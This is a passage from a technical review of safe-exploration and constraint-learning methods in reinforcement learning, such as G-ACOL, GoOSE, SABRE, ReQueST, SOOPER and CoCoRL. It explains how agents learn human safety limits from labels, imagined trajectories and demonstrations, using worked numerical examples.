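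These numbers are partly due to the verdicts being yes/no. If a controller is acceptable when fewer than 50% of rides lead to an objection, and its true rate is 49%, it takes about 9,600 rides to distinguish 49% from 50% with a 95% confidence interval. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent. This may be reasonable if each comes from a different customer, but an owner who judges the same ride 100 times will probably repeat herself, which won't average out a mistake.

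The tuned version always found the right answer once its intervals were wide enough, but the researchers could check this only because they knew the true constraint. A manufacturer wouldn't know it, so it would have to choose the width on other problems and hope that it also suits the new one. The best way to choose tests also varied with the problem. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues report that testing the undecided option with the highest reward beat G-ACOL on randomly generated problems, although G-ACOL did as well or better everywhere else.

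### Constraints and penalties in a new situation

A manufacturer that has paid for these judgements will want to use them for more than one task. Lindner and colleagues measured how well constraints and penalties transfer between the three driving scenes described earlier. One controller maximises the reward subject to the constraint. The other maximises θᵀx − λφᵀx, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both use the true weights φ, so the comparison covers only how to use knowledge of the constraint, not how to acquire it.

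No single λ was best in all three scenes, and in each scene even the smallest λ that kept the car within the limit gave less reward than the constraint did. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 1 and there are three controllers:

| Controller | Reward | Constraint value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |

The constraint selects the medium controller, but no penalty does. The fast controller scores highest if λ is below 3, and the slow one scores highest if λ is above 3.

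The evidence for better transfer comes from three scenes in one simulator, with constraint weights that Lindner and colleagues chose themselves. Their constraint is a single weighted sum of behaviours such as leaving the lane, speeding and getting close to other cars. A car that keeps to its lane can therefore get a little closer to another car and still satisfy the constraint. They acknowledge that a single sum may not suit rules of this kind and suggest using several separate constraints.

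### What an unsafe test can reveal

Testing a clearly unsafe option can be an efficient way to learn about the safe ones. Another of the paper's problems has ten options evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Higher options have more reward, and an option's constraint value is the option multiplied by a slope φ. The true slope is 1 and the limit is 0.25, so the best safe option is 2/9.

Suppose the agent knows the limit and has to estimate the slope φ. A test at x returns φx plus noise, so dividing the result by x gives an estimate of φ with an error equal to the noise divided by x. This error is 4.5 times as large at x = 2/9 as at x = 1. Averaging n tests reduces the error by a factor of √n, so the agent needs about 20 tests at 2/9 to estimate the slope as accurately as it would with one test at 1.

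G-ACOL can't take full advantage of this, because it tests only undecided options. It soon finds that option 1 is unsafe and moves on to lower ones. Its estimate of the slope must be accurate to within 25% to rule out 3/9, and to within 12.5% to accept 2/9. Halving the error takes four times as much information, so three quarters of the information has to come from tests at 2/9, after G-ACOL has ruled out every higher option.

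An agent that can test only options it has already shown to be safe is even worse off. It has to test at 1/9, where each test provides a quarter as much information as at 2/9 and 1/81 as much as at 1. In the paper's experiment, a method restricted in this way after a random start needed many more tests than G-ACOL. In the other simulated problems, it got stuck and never found the answer. Whether G-ACOL is preferable outside a simulator depends on how much harm each violation does.

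### When every test must be safe

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) applies the same idea, learning only what matters, to problems where every test must be safe. Its method, Goal Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE), is an add-on for search algorithms that ignore safety. When the search algorithm proposes an option, GoOSE lets the agent try it only after safe tests of other options have shown that it is safe.

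This assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe option and that each option has a safety score q(x), which changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. The score is zero or higher if the option is safe. Each test returns the option's score plus noise. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results to calculate a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each option's score.

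GoOSE uses these bounds to maintain two sets. An option x is in the pessimistic set if some option z that is already known to be safe satisfies

l(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≥ 0

The optimistic set uses the upper bound instead:

u(z) − L × distance(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

Here ε is the precision beyond which the agent stops measuring. Options in the pessimistic set are safe even if the true scores are as low as the data allow. Options in the optimistic set might still prove safe. GoOSE applies each rule repeatedly, each time starting from the options it has just added.

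In the speed dial example, suppose the owner can give a numerical score for how much room is left before a speed becomes unacceptable. Tests at 200 show that the score there is between 30 and 80, and the score is known to change by at most 0.5 per setting. Every setting up to 260 is therefore safe, even if the score at 200 is only 30. If the score is 80, every setting up to 360 is safe, leaving ε aside.

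If the search algorithm proposes 240, the robot can try it immediately without finding out where the limit is. If the algorithm proposes 300, the robot first runs more tests at safe settings, choosing those that could show that 300, or a setting on the way to it, is safe. If the tests remove 300 from the optimistic set, the search algorithm has to propose another setting.

A mobile robot needs both a safe destination and a safe way to get there and back. GoOSE excludes any place without such a route from its pessimistic set. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds its pessimistic set from these two conditions.

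Earlier safe methods tried to map the whole safe region, including parts irrelevant to the task. Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with one of them, SMDP, in 800 simulated grid worlds where the agent had to find a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples. They then used terrain maps of 16 locations on Mars to simulate a rover that had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees. GoOSE found its first path with 30.0% as many samples as SMDP, while a third method, SEO, needed 38.4%. SEO's exploration cost was 0.7% of SMDP's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE, but SEO took far more computation and could not guarantee finding a path if one existed.

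If its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, GoOSE never makes an unsafe test. The theorem also limits the number of tests, but this limit grows with the size of the whole region that the agent can reach safely. In the worst case, GoOSE may have to map all of that region, as the earlier methods do. The savings are experimental results, and they depend on the goal lying in a direction that makes much of the region irrelevant. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because they used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires and did not use L. The rover also measured slopes, which takes no human effort, and people's scores may be noisier or change less smoothly.

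Safe testing also limits which options the agent can ever find. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that an agent cannot expect to discover safe policies that are disconnected from those it already knows, because reaching them would require running policies that might be unsafe. If a robot's motor shakes dangerously between 400 and 450 but runs smoothly at 600, a robot that starts from "off" will never reach 600. It can find only the best option reachable through safe tests. ACOL avoids this limit because it can test 600 directly.

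Later methods apply the two sets to other kinds of problem. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) tunes the settings of a controller. In one example, the fifth target is in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one. The algorithm works towards its targets through safe settings, reaches the goal at the 15th test and finds the best setting at the 28th. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where the same action can have different results. It picks an unverified state that would help the agent reach its goal, then plans a path through verified states from which the agent can return.

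The agent can also use the two sets to decide when to stop exploring. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) solves the control problem once with the pessimistic constraints and once with the optimistic ones. Suppose the first solution has a cost of 12 and the second 11.5. More exploration could then reduce the cost by at most about 0.5. If that isn't worth the effort, the agent can stop, even if it still knows little about much of the safe region.

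### When the reward is unknown as well

So far the agent has known the reward of every option, or has left the search for it to another algorithm. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker et al., 2022) considers an agent that has to learn both the reward and the constraint, and that can test unsafe options. The agent can eliminate an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that a safe option has more reward. The paper's algorithm, BESIDE, uses whichever is easier to show.

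Suppose option A is the best safe option. Option B has almost the same reward but is far over the limit, while option C is barely over the limit but has much less reward. The number of tests needed to detect a difference is proportional to one over the square of that difference. If B's reward differs from A's by 0.01 and its constraint value is 0.4 over the limit, comparing rewards takes 1,600 times as many tests as showing that B is unsafe. C is quicker to rule out by comparing rewards. The agent still has to show that A is safe before recommending it.

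Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with a method that first identifies the safe options and then finds the best of them. In a problem with 100 options where the best one was hard to prove safe, BESIDE needed as few as about half the tests. They also adapted the idea to choosing which examples a person should label. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, while keeping false positives below 15% of all positive predictions. The adapted method generally needed half as many labels as random selection to reach a given rate of false positives.

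Each test in BESIDE measures both an option's reward and its constraint values. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) allows separate tests, as when a laboratory measures a drug's potency in one experiment and its toxicity in another. The agent can reject an option after finding one violated constraint, but it has to check every constraint before recommending an option. The paper's algorithm compares the most promising options and tests the constraint that each is most likely to violate.

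They compared it with four other strategies on problems with five options and three constraints. The table shows how many tests each strategy needed relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs:

| Problem | Safety first | Reward first | All tests on selected options | All tests on every remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every option with a higher reward is clearly unsafe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
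| All options are safe | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Mixture of safe and unsafe options | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

Each fixed order works well only on problems that suit it. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm needs more tests than the better order in the first two problems, but it clearly beats all four strategies in the mixed problem. However, it counts all tests equally. If passengers' time is the main concern, the manufacturer should measure speed as accurately as it needs to before it asks anyone to ride. In the extreme case where speed tests don't count at all, the problem becomes the one that Lindner and colleagues study.

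All these methods keep testing until they are confident enough of the answer, but a passenger may agree to only 50 rides. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) fixes the number of tests in advance and looks for the best safe option within that budget, with both reward and cost unknown. G-ACOL can also stop early and recommend the best option it has already shown to be safe. If its confidence intervals are correct, stopping early may leave the manufacturer with a slower controller, but not an unsafe one.

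## Can an agent learn the limits without crossing them?

Adaptive Constraint Learning, the method for choosing among controllers, may test options that turn out to be unsafe, so it needs a simulator where a crash harms nobody. A cleaning robot in a real house needs another way to learn how close it may go to a staircase. It could stop before a doubtful move and ask about it later, which is the approach Bennett and colleagues study. It could also show its owner a predicted video of the move and ask about that. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. In both cases a person labels dangerous behaviour that the robot has not carried out.

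### Rules that fit every answer so far

Bennett and colleagues call their method SABRE (SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning). The robot works in episodes of H steps. Between episodes, it can ask the owner whether an action is safe in a situation it has already been in, even if it didn't take that action, and the owner answers yes or no. The robot starts with a policy known to be safe, such as standing still, and a class of candidate rules, each of which classifies every action in every situation as safe or unsafe.

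Suppose the robot starts 60 cm from the top of the stairs, and each forward move covers 10 cm. Each candidate rule has the form "driving forward is safe from t cm or more", with a different value of t. The owner's limit is 40 cm, but the robot doesn't know this.

| Episode | Robot stops at | Is driving forward from there safe? | Values of t that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cm | Yes | 60 or less |
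| 2 | 50 cm | Yes | 50 or less |
| 3 | 40 cm | Yes | 40 or less |
| 4 | 30 cm | No | Above 30, up to 40 |

The robot finds the limit with four labels and no violations. It asks the last question at 30 cm, but it got there by driving forward from 40 cm, which is allowed.

The rules that agree with every label so far form the version space. If F is the class of rules and D is the set of labelled examples, each with a situation s, an action a and an answer c, then

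V(D) = { f in F : f(s, a) = c for every (s, a, c) in D }

The region of disagreement for an action contains every situation in which two of the remaining rules give different answers:

RDᵃ(D) = { s : f(s, a) ≠ f′(s, a) for some f and f′ in V(D) }

After the second episode, for example, t could be 50 or 20. Driving forward from 40 cm is allowed under one of these rules but not the other, so that situation is in the region.

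SABRE runs only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. One of those rules is true, so the robot can stay safe without knowing which. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat an unknown feature as locked, but their robot had a model of the house and could ask about anything in it. SABRE's robot can ask only about situations it has observed, so it can't halve the possibilities with each question, as was possible in the speed dial example, and has to approach the stairs one move at a time.

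### Looking for disputed situations

A robot that is only cautious may miss better policies that are also safe. Let U(D) be the highest probability, under any truly safe policy, of meeting a disputed situation during an episode. Bennett and colleagues prove that a policy known to be safe satisfies

shortfall against the best safe policy ≤ shortfall against the best known-safe policy + H × U(D)

Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a dispute can reduce the total reward of an H-step episode by at most H. If an episode has 20 steps and U(D) is 0.001, not knowing the rest of the rule reduces the total reward by at most 0.02 on average. So the robot can ignore disputes that a safe policy would almost never run into.

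The obvious approach is to pursue the task, stop at any disputed situation and ask about it afterwards. The robot would then learn about the limits only where the task happened to take it. Bennett and colleagues found it difficult to guarantee how fast the disputes would disappear this way or how many questions the robot would ask, because the robot may follow a different policy in every episode. SABRE instead sets the task aside and looks for disputes:

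1. It fixes the set of policies that all remaining rules call safe.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches this set for a policy that reaches disputed situations as often as possible. Its reward is 1 in a disputed situation and 0 elsewhere.
3. The robot runs this policy for a batch of episodes. The owner labels the disputed actions in the situations it met, and SABRE removes the rules that her answers contradict.
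4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, SABRE returns to step 1 with a larger set of safe policies.

In the theorem, this takes H rounds because each round extends the robot's knowledge by one step, much as each answer allowed one more move towards the stairs. The robot then switches to the real reward and looks for the best policy it knows to be safe.

### The cost in labels and episodes

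The theorem guarantees that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training and that its final policy is safe. If the assumptions hold, this is certain and not just highly probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy also earns a reward within ε of the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the upper bounds are

labels: A × H² × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ) × C

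episodes: H⁴ × (1/ε) × log(1/δ) × C + H × d × n(ε/H², δ)

A is the number of actions, and n is the number of episodes the reinforcement learning algorithm needs for the accuracy in brackets. d measures how many policies are needed to cover the situations that safe policies can reach. C combines d with the complexity of the rule class and a measure of how quickly disputes disappear as the remaining rules approach the true one.

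The number of labels grows slowly because the robot asks only about disputed actions. If one episode in a thousand still runs into a dispute, the robot needs about a thousand episodes to find one, but the owner labels only the disputed actions in that episode. Each batch of episodes at least halves the chance of a dispute under the policy the robot ran, until that chance is negligible, so the number of batches grows with log(1/ε). The length of each batch grows with 1/ε.

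For the three types of environment the paper analyzes, the reinforcement learning algorithms themselves need a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on episodes by about 100, but only roughly doubles the bound on labels. The bounds are far too loose to predict actual numbers. In the simplest type of environment, the bound on episodes includes a factor of H⁸, which is 25.6 billion for a 20-step task.

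The experiment used far fewer episodes, with 7,000 in each of five repetitions. The robot spent the first 5,500 learning the safety rule, the next 1,000 learning the task and the last 500 using the policy it had found. Bennett and colleagues built a small environment with four actions, five steps per episode and 21 underlying states, each of which could produce infinitely many observations. One path was unsafe. A second had high rewards but revealed the safety rule slowly, while a third had low rewards and revealed it quickly. The fourth was the safe policy's path, which earned no reward.

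SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached a near-optimal reward. It queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Over 7,000 five-step episodes, or 35,000 actions, that is about 70 labels, or 280 counting all four actions in every situation. A standard algorithm with no safety rules reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions along the way.

The environment suited SABRE because the low-reward path was the best place to learn the rule. Even so, the obvious approach of pursuing the task and stopping where the candidate rules disagreed also did very well, though SABRE learned the rule in fewer rounds of labelling and found a near-optimal policy sooner. The labels came from the simulation and the true rule was among the candidates, so the experiment shows that the method works as designed, but not how well a person could label a real robot's camera images.

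### Why yes/no labels leave more in doubt

Bennett and colleagues use yes/no labels because people find them more natural to give than scores, but these labels generalise less. The paper illustrates this with situations arranged along a line and a rule known to be a half-space, meaning here that everything on one side of an unknown point is safe. The owner has labelled one cluster of situations safe and another unsafe. The boundary could lie anywhere between the two clusters, so the whole gap is in the region of disagreement, even though every label is exact.

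The second half of the picture shows the same situations with numeric scores, which are positive when the situation is safe. The scores are noisy, but their average follows a straight line. Fitting that line shows roughly where it crosses zero, leaving only a narrow strip around the crossing in doubt at 95% confidence.

Scores can also help the robot estimate a limit before it has asked about anything unsafe. In the staircase example, the robot can't tell from the first two yes answers how far away the limit is. As with the speed dial, two exact scores would be enough if the score falls in a straight line. Scores of 25 at 60 cm and 15 at 50 cm, for example, put the limit at 35 cm. But if the score drops more steeply near the stairs, a robot relying on this calculation could go too far.

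### What the guarantee needs

SABRE's guarantee depends on a safe starting policy, a class of rules that contains the true one, and correct labels. A single wrong label can make the robot unsafe, even if a safe action was labeled unsafe.

Suppose there are only two candidate rules, "keep off carpets" and "keep off cables", and the second is true. The owner mistakenly says that driving onto a bare carpet is unsafe. This answer contradicts the cable rule, so SABRE discards that rule. The remaining carpet rule allows the robot to drive over cables. In Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, a mistaken "no" only reduces the reward.

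The same thing happens even when the owner answers correctly, if she objects to both carpets and cables and no candidate rule covers both. Her answer about the carpet again removes the rule that would have protected the cables. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on the rule class a major limitation. A richer class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it leaves more actions in dispute, and its complexity increases both bounds. It can also be harder to compute with. If each rule is a weighted sum of known features, the robot can check whether an action is in dispute by solving linear programmes. For rules in general, such as neural networks, the paper offers only heuristics.

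The owner must also be able to judge an action from a camera image, without having seen the robot perform it.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

SABRE's robot has to get close to a danger before it can ask about it. Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), instead generates the dangerous situation for a person to label. ReQueST's agent doesn't know the reward, so the labels have to teach it the task as well as the limits.

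The agent first builds a model of the environment by recording runs and training a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. When the states are camera images, one network compresses each image to a short list of numbers (32 in the paper's driving game), and another turns predicted numbers back into an image a person can view. The model also gives the probability p(τ) of any imagined run τ.

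The agent then searches for a run worth asking about by solving

max over τ of J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The second term favours realistic runs, and J favours informative ones. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J in turn:

| The imagined run has | The user's labels can reveal |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement among four copies of the reward model | Where a goal or danger zone ends |
| The highest predicted reward | Behaviour that the agent wrongly expects to be good |
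| The lowest predicted reward | Dangerous states, which are rare in recorded runs |
| The greatest difference from runs already labelled | Areas nobody has asked about yet |

The user labels each step of the run as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent retrains its reward model on these labels and generates new queries, until the user is satisfied with what it has learned. The agent chooses its actions using model predictive control. It predicts the results of different action sequences, carries out the first part of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

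The agent can therefore trade the penalty for an unsafe state against reward. In the driving game Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracted 1 for each step off the road, because they wanted to avoid an overly cautious driver. With those numbers, an agent with a perfect reward model would still drive on the grass for nine steps to reach one new patch of road.

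### Unsafe states never visited

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any of them. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner of a square, with a goal nearby and a trap in the upper right. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap, which it never entered. Two comparison methods used human feedback only on runs from the training corner. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

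This result doesn't show that an agent can learn safely from a model trained on data. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the model by hand, and each query showed a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square. Simulated users gave the labels. ReQueST also had no advantage when the agent started the test in the same corner as in training. The driving game used a learned model, and ReQueST earned more reward than the comparison methods. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward reduced its performance the most, which suggests that the imagined unsafe driving was useful.

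In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with real people. Their agent saw a simulated 3D platform in first person and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. To provide data for the model, twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours, with instructions to go everywhere but not fall. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging short clips of imagined behaviour by drawing a curve that rose when the agent was near an apple and dropped sharply when it was near the edge.

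The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, compared with one for random movement and three for a standard reinforcement learning agent. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during training. Rahtz and colleagues think more careful contractors could bring that number close to zero.

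The model took 160 of the 170 hours of human effort. Planning was also slow. A 900-step episode, which represents about 15 seconds of movement, took about 15 minutes to run on 50 machines in parallel.

### Driving inside the model

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) return to Car Racing and let a user create the imagined runs. The user drives inside the learned model with the arrow keys and sometimes leaves the road on purpose. The user then watches pairs of clips from these runs and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

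Ten imagined runs took about five minutes to drive. In the same game, the computer took more than three minutes to generate one 50-step ReQueST clip, so 75 clips meant about four hours of waiting, not counting labelling. The new method's best version used 500 pairs of clips, which took about 66 minutes to judge. The safety questions added less than a second per pair.

Training gives answers about safety more weight than ordinary preferences. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than it did with two versions of the method without safety questions. It also earned less reward than with either version, significantly less in one comparison, partly because it slowed down for bends. The paper's argument for its theorem on safety priority shows only that safety answers influence the reward model more strongly during training. It does not limit the number of violations.

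Other recent work also trains policies inside learned models. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a model on recorded driving data to predict future scenes, a cost and a probability of safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a model that predicts video. It treats the safety cost as a constraint, separate from the task reward, whereas ReQueST combines the two in a single score.

### Where the model's data come from

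An agent that trains only in a learned model causes no violations while it trains, but somebody has to record the runs that the model learns from.

| Experiment | Source of the model | Unsafe behaviour in the recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 2019 | Written by hand | No runs needed |
| Car Racing, 2019 | Random driving | Possible |
| Apple collection, 2022 | Contractors told to avoid the edge | Accidental falls |
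| Car Racing, 2026 | 600 runs by people, mostly safe | Some, on purpose |

Papers don't always include these violations in their results. Rahtz and colleagues count the contractors' falls as violations during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues start counting after the recordings are complete, so they describe their training as completely safe and compare it with about 50,000 steps on the grass for a standard reinforcement learning agent. The true figure for their method is above zero, though the difference is probably still large.

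Reddy and colleagues argue that one model can be used for many tasks, which spreads the harm of collecting its data across them. If collecting the data causes 100 violations and the model is then used for 50 tasks, that is two violations per task. They also suggest learning from safe experts or from recordings of past failures, which would cause no new violations.

The studies suggest different answers to whether the recordings must include unsafe behaviour. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every run with a fall, trained a new model and collected new judgements, the resulting agent was about as safe as before. The recordings didn't need to include falls because contractors had marked getting too close to the edge as bad. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some failures, in a harmless form if necessary, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

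Whether an agent has to fail to learn a limit probably depends on whether the danger is visible in advance. An agent can see a cliff edge from a distance, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor can break the cup just by opening its gripper, and nothing looks wrong until then. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping the model generalises to porcelain.

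### When the imagined scene is wrong

A correct answer gives no protection if the model predicts the wrong effect, as with the box that rolled into a lamp. A hazard missing from the recordings is also likely to be missing from the imagined scenes, so nobody can object to it.

Long predictions are less reliable than short ones. As *SafeDojo* explains, the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones, so errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly with 99% probability and never recovers from an error would get 50 steps in a row right about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37%. Model predictive control limits this error by restarting its predictions from a real observation when it replans, but the agent in the apple task carried out 50 actions before it replanned.

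Such errors appeared in the apple experiment. In one version of the task, if the dangerous objects were out of view at the start, the model invented them in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues changed where the agent could start. Apples appeared and disappeared in the model's predictions, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractors were told to give a neutral score to any clip too blurry to understand. This was a reasonable instruction, but a dangerous scene could receive a neutral score simply because the model predicted it badly.

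Searching for informative queries can make this worse, because the most informative scene may be one that could never happen. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when they required every imagined run to follow the model's predictions. Without that requirement, the videos looked less realistic.

A rough model can be enough for a simple task. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one model on only 25 recorded runs instead of 600. The model could barely reproduce bends in the road, but as long as training included safety questions, the car drove only slightly worse than it did with the 600-run model. With ten runs, the car could hardly drive at all. The reward model seems to have relied on colour, because the car did well when either the road or the grass changed colour but much worse when both did.

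They also tested wrong answers. When they randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the version with safety questions remained almost as safe. Wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip did much more damage. The car's safety partly held up with errors in up to 10% of these answers, but broke down above 15%. A single wrong answer can invalidate SABRE's guarantee. This method has no guarantee, but its performance still depends on people recognising the dangerous clips.

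Ideally, one could test the finished agent inside the model before it acts in the real world. Rahtz and colleagues could not, because their model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real environment closely enough. The reward model's results on held-out judgements were also a poor guide to how well the agent performed. So they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the environment itself, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application.

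## How many trials do safe examples save?

If the recorded runs that train a model of the environment include a person doing the task safely, the agent can also copy that run at once and look for a better way later.

In the speed dial example, suppose the owner has driven the robot herself at setting 600. Every setting up to 600 is then safe, and her limit is one of the 424 settings from 600 to 1,023. Finding it by repeated halving takes at most nine trials, compared with ten for the original 1,024 settings, so her example saves only one trial. The example helps much more in a house where no violation is tolerable, because the robot previously had to stay off and can now work at 600 immediately. If the robot also knows that she was driving as fast as she would accept, it knows that her limit is 600 without any trials.

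### Exploring from a safe starting policy

SABRE's guarantee also needed a safe starting policy, but standing still was enough. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from one or more safe policies, which could come from a simulator or from demonstrations. The agent isn't given an exact model of what its actions do, so it learns one that gives each prediction a margin of error. It counts a policy as safe only if the expected total cost stays within the limit d under every model inside that margin.

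The agent first explores for a fixed number of episodes, ignoring the task's reward. In each episode, it runs the safe policy for which the model's predictions are least certain. The new data narrow the margin of error, so more policies pass the safety test and the agent can try those next. After these episodes, it looks for the highest reward.

If the assumptions hold, the agent stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. After enough exploration, it also finds a policy within ε of the best one it can reach by H such expansions. The required number of episodes grows with

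(H + 1) × T⁶ / ε²

and with the complexity of the environment, where T is the number of steps in an episode. For 100-step episodes, T⁶ alone is a trillion. The experiments needed far less. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes and incurred no cost at all. A version that ignored the margin of error did incur costs, though it also earned more reward afterwards.

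As and colleagues then tested a version with neural networks and camera images. A network with random initial weights has no information about safety, so they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising violations. After that, it still sometimes broke the limit, but much less than the other methods did. The 200,000 steps were less than 5% of the data, but a robot in a house could not collect them safely.

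### Falling back when the budget runs low

A more recent method, SOOPER, lets the agent pursue its task from the start. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give it a cautious starting policy and a rule for when to switch to it. Before each action, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ × (estimated cost of this action, followed by the starting policy) < d

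The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model is uncertain. The agent takes the action if the sum is below d, and otherwise takes the starting policy's action.

Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. The agent's cost so far is 4, and the estimate for its next action is 5. The sum is 9, so the agent takes the action, which adds 1 and brings the cost so far to 5. The estimate for the following action is 6, for a sum of 11, so the agent switches to the starting policy. The expected total is still at most 9, because the earlier estimate of 5 included 1 for the action and 4 for the rest of the run under the starting policy.

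The agent improves its own policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would trigger a switch, and the agent then receives as its reward a low estimate of what the starting policy would still earn. If that estimate is 3 and the agent can earn 5 by staying clear of the limit, it learns to stay clear. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so it explores while working on the task.

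Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total regret over N episodes relative to always using the best safe policy. The bound grows as √N times a factor for how much there is to learn about the environment. If that factor stayed constant, running 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth. The proof for ActSafe covers only the final policy, and the agent's reward during exploration can be arbitrarily poor.

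SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks in which the starting policy came from a slightly different simulator. It also stayed within the limit on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the starting policy.

These results concern average costs. In the simulations, Wendl and colleagues generally averaged over 128 runs, so a single run could exceed the limit. For the real car, the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little cost.

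A good starting policy can serve as the fallback and as the first version of the agent's own policy, and one test separates these two benefits. It used a navigation task with the goal halved in size, which made it harder to find, and a starting policy trained on the larger goal. The agent learned fastest when it used this policy in both roles. When a simple braking routine replaced the policy as the fallback only, the agent stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes with either fallback. Here the starting policy saved trials mainly by showing the agent roughly where to go.

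The starting policy doesn't have to be very good. In another navigation task, SOOPER reached near-optimal rewards from three starting policies with different levels of caution. Starting too cautiously therefore slowed it somewhat but reduced its final reward only a little.

SOOPER and ActSafe both learn what the agent's actions do, while the environment supplies the costs. If the limits exist only in the owner's judgement, the robot can act safely by following a starting policy, but it can't learn from that policy which changes she would accept. Her demonstrations may contain some of that information, since she presumably avoided what she would not allow.

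### Forbidden or merely unhelpful?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from demonstrations. The agent usually starts with a known reward and searches for constraints that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best choice.

Suppose that crossing the carpet is worth 10 and the detour is worth 6, as before, and that a route through the garden is worth 4. The owner takes the detour. If she wanted the highest reward, something must have kept her off the carpet. But her choice doesn't show whether the garden is off limits, because she would have preferred the detour even if the garden were allowed.

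In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) turn this reasoning into a test. For an action a that the expert never takes in state s, they calculate the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the reward the expert can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking a once and then following the expert. If the advantage is positive, the expert gave up reward by avoiding the action, so its constraint cost must be higher than that of what the expert did. If the advantage is zero or negative, the method adds no constraint, because it looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstration.

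This allows the robot to enter the garden, whereas Zhang and colleagues would keep it out until the owner gave permission. The difference doesn't matter while the robot has the same task, because the route through the garden is slower. But if its next job is to fetch something from the shed, the garden may be the quickest route, and the robot would take it without any evidence that the owner allows this.

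### Mixtures of safe behaviour

The test above also requires knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Human drivers have different destinations and preferences, which a recording may not reveal. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore ask what an agent can infer if it knows only that every demonstration was safe. They call their method Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

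CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its average feature totals. Suppose that one feature counts the doors a household robot opens in a run and another counts the boxes it moves. One demonstrated policy averages (2, 0), or two doors and no boxes, and another averages (0, 2). The robot doesn't know the constraint, but it assumes that the constraint is a weighted sum of these totals with an upper limit:

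φ₁ × doors + φ₂ × boxes ≤ ξ

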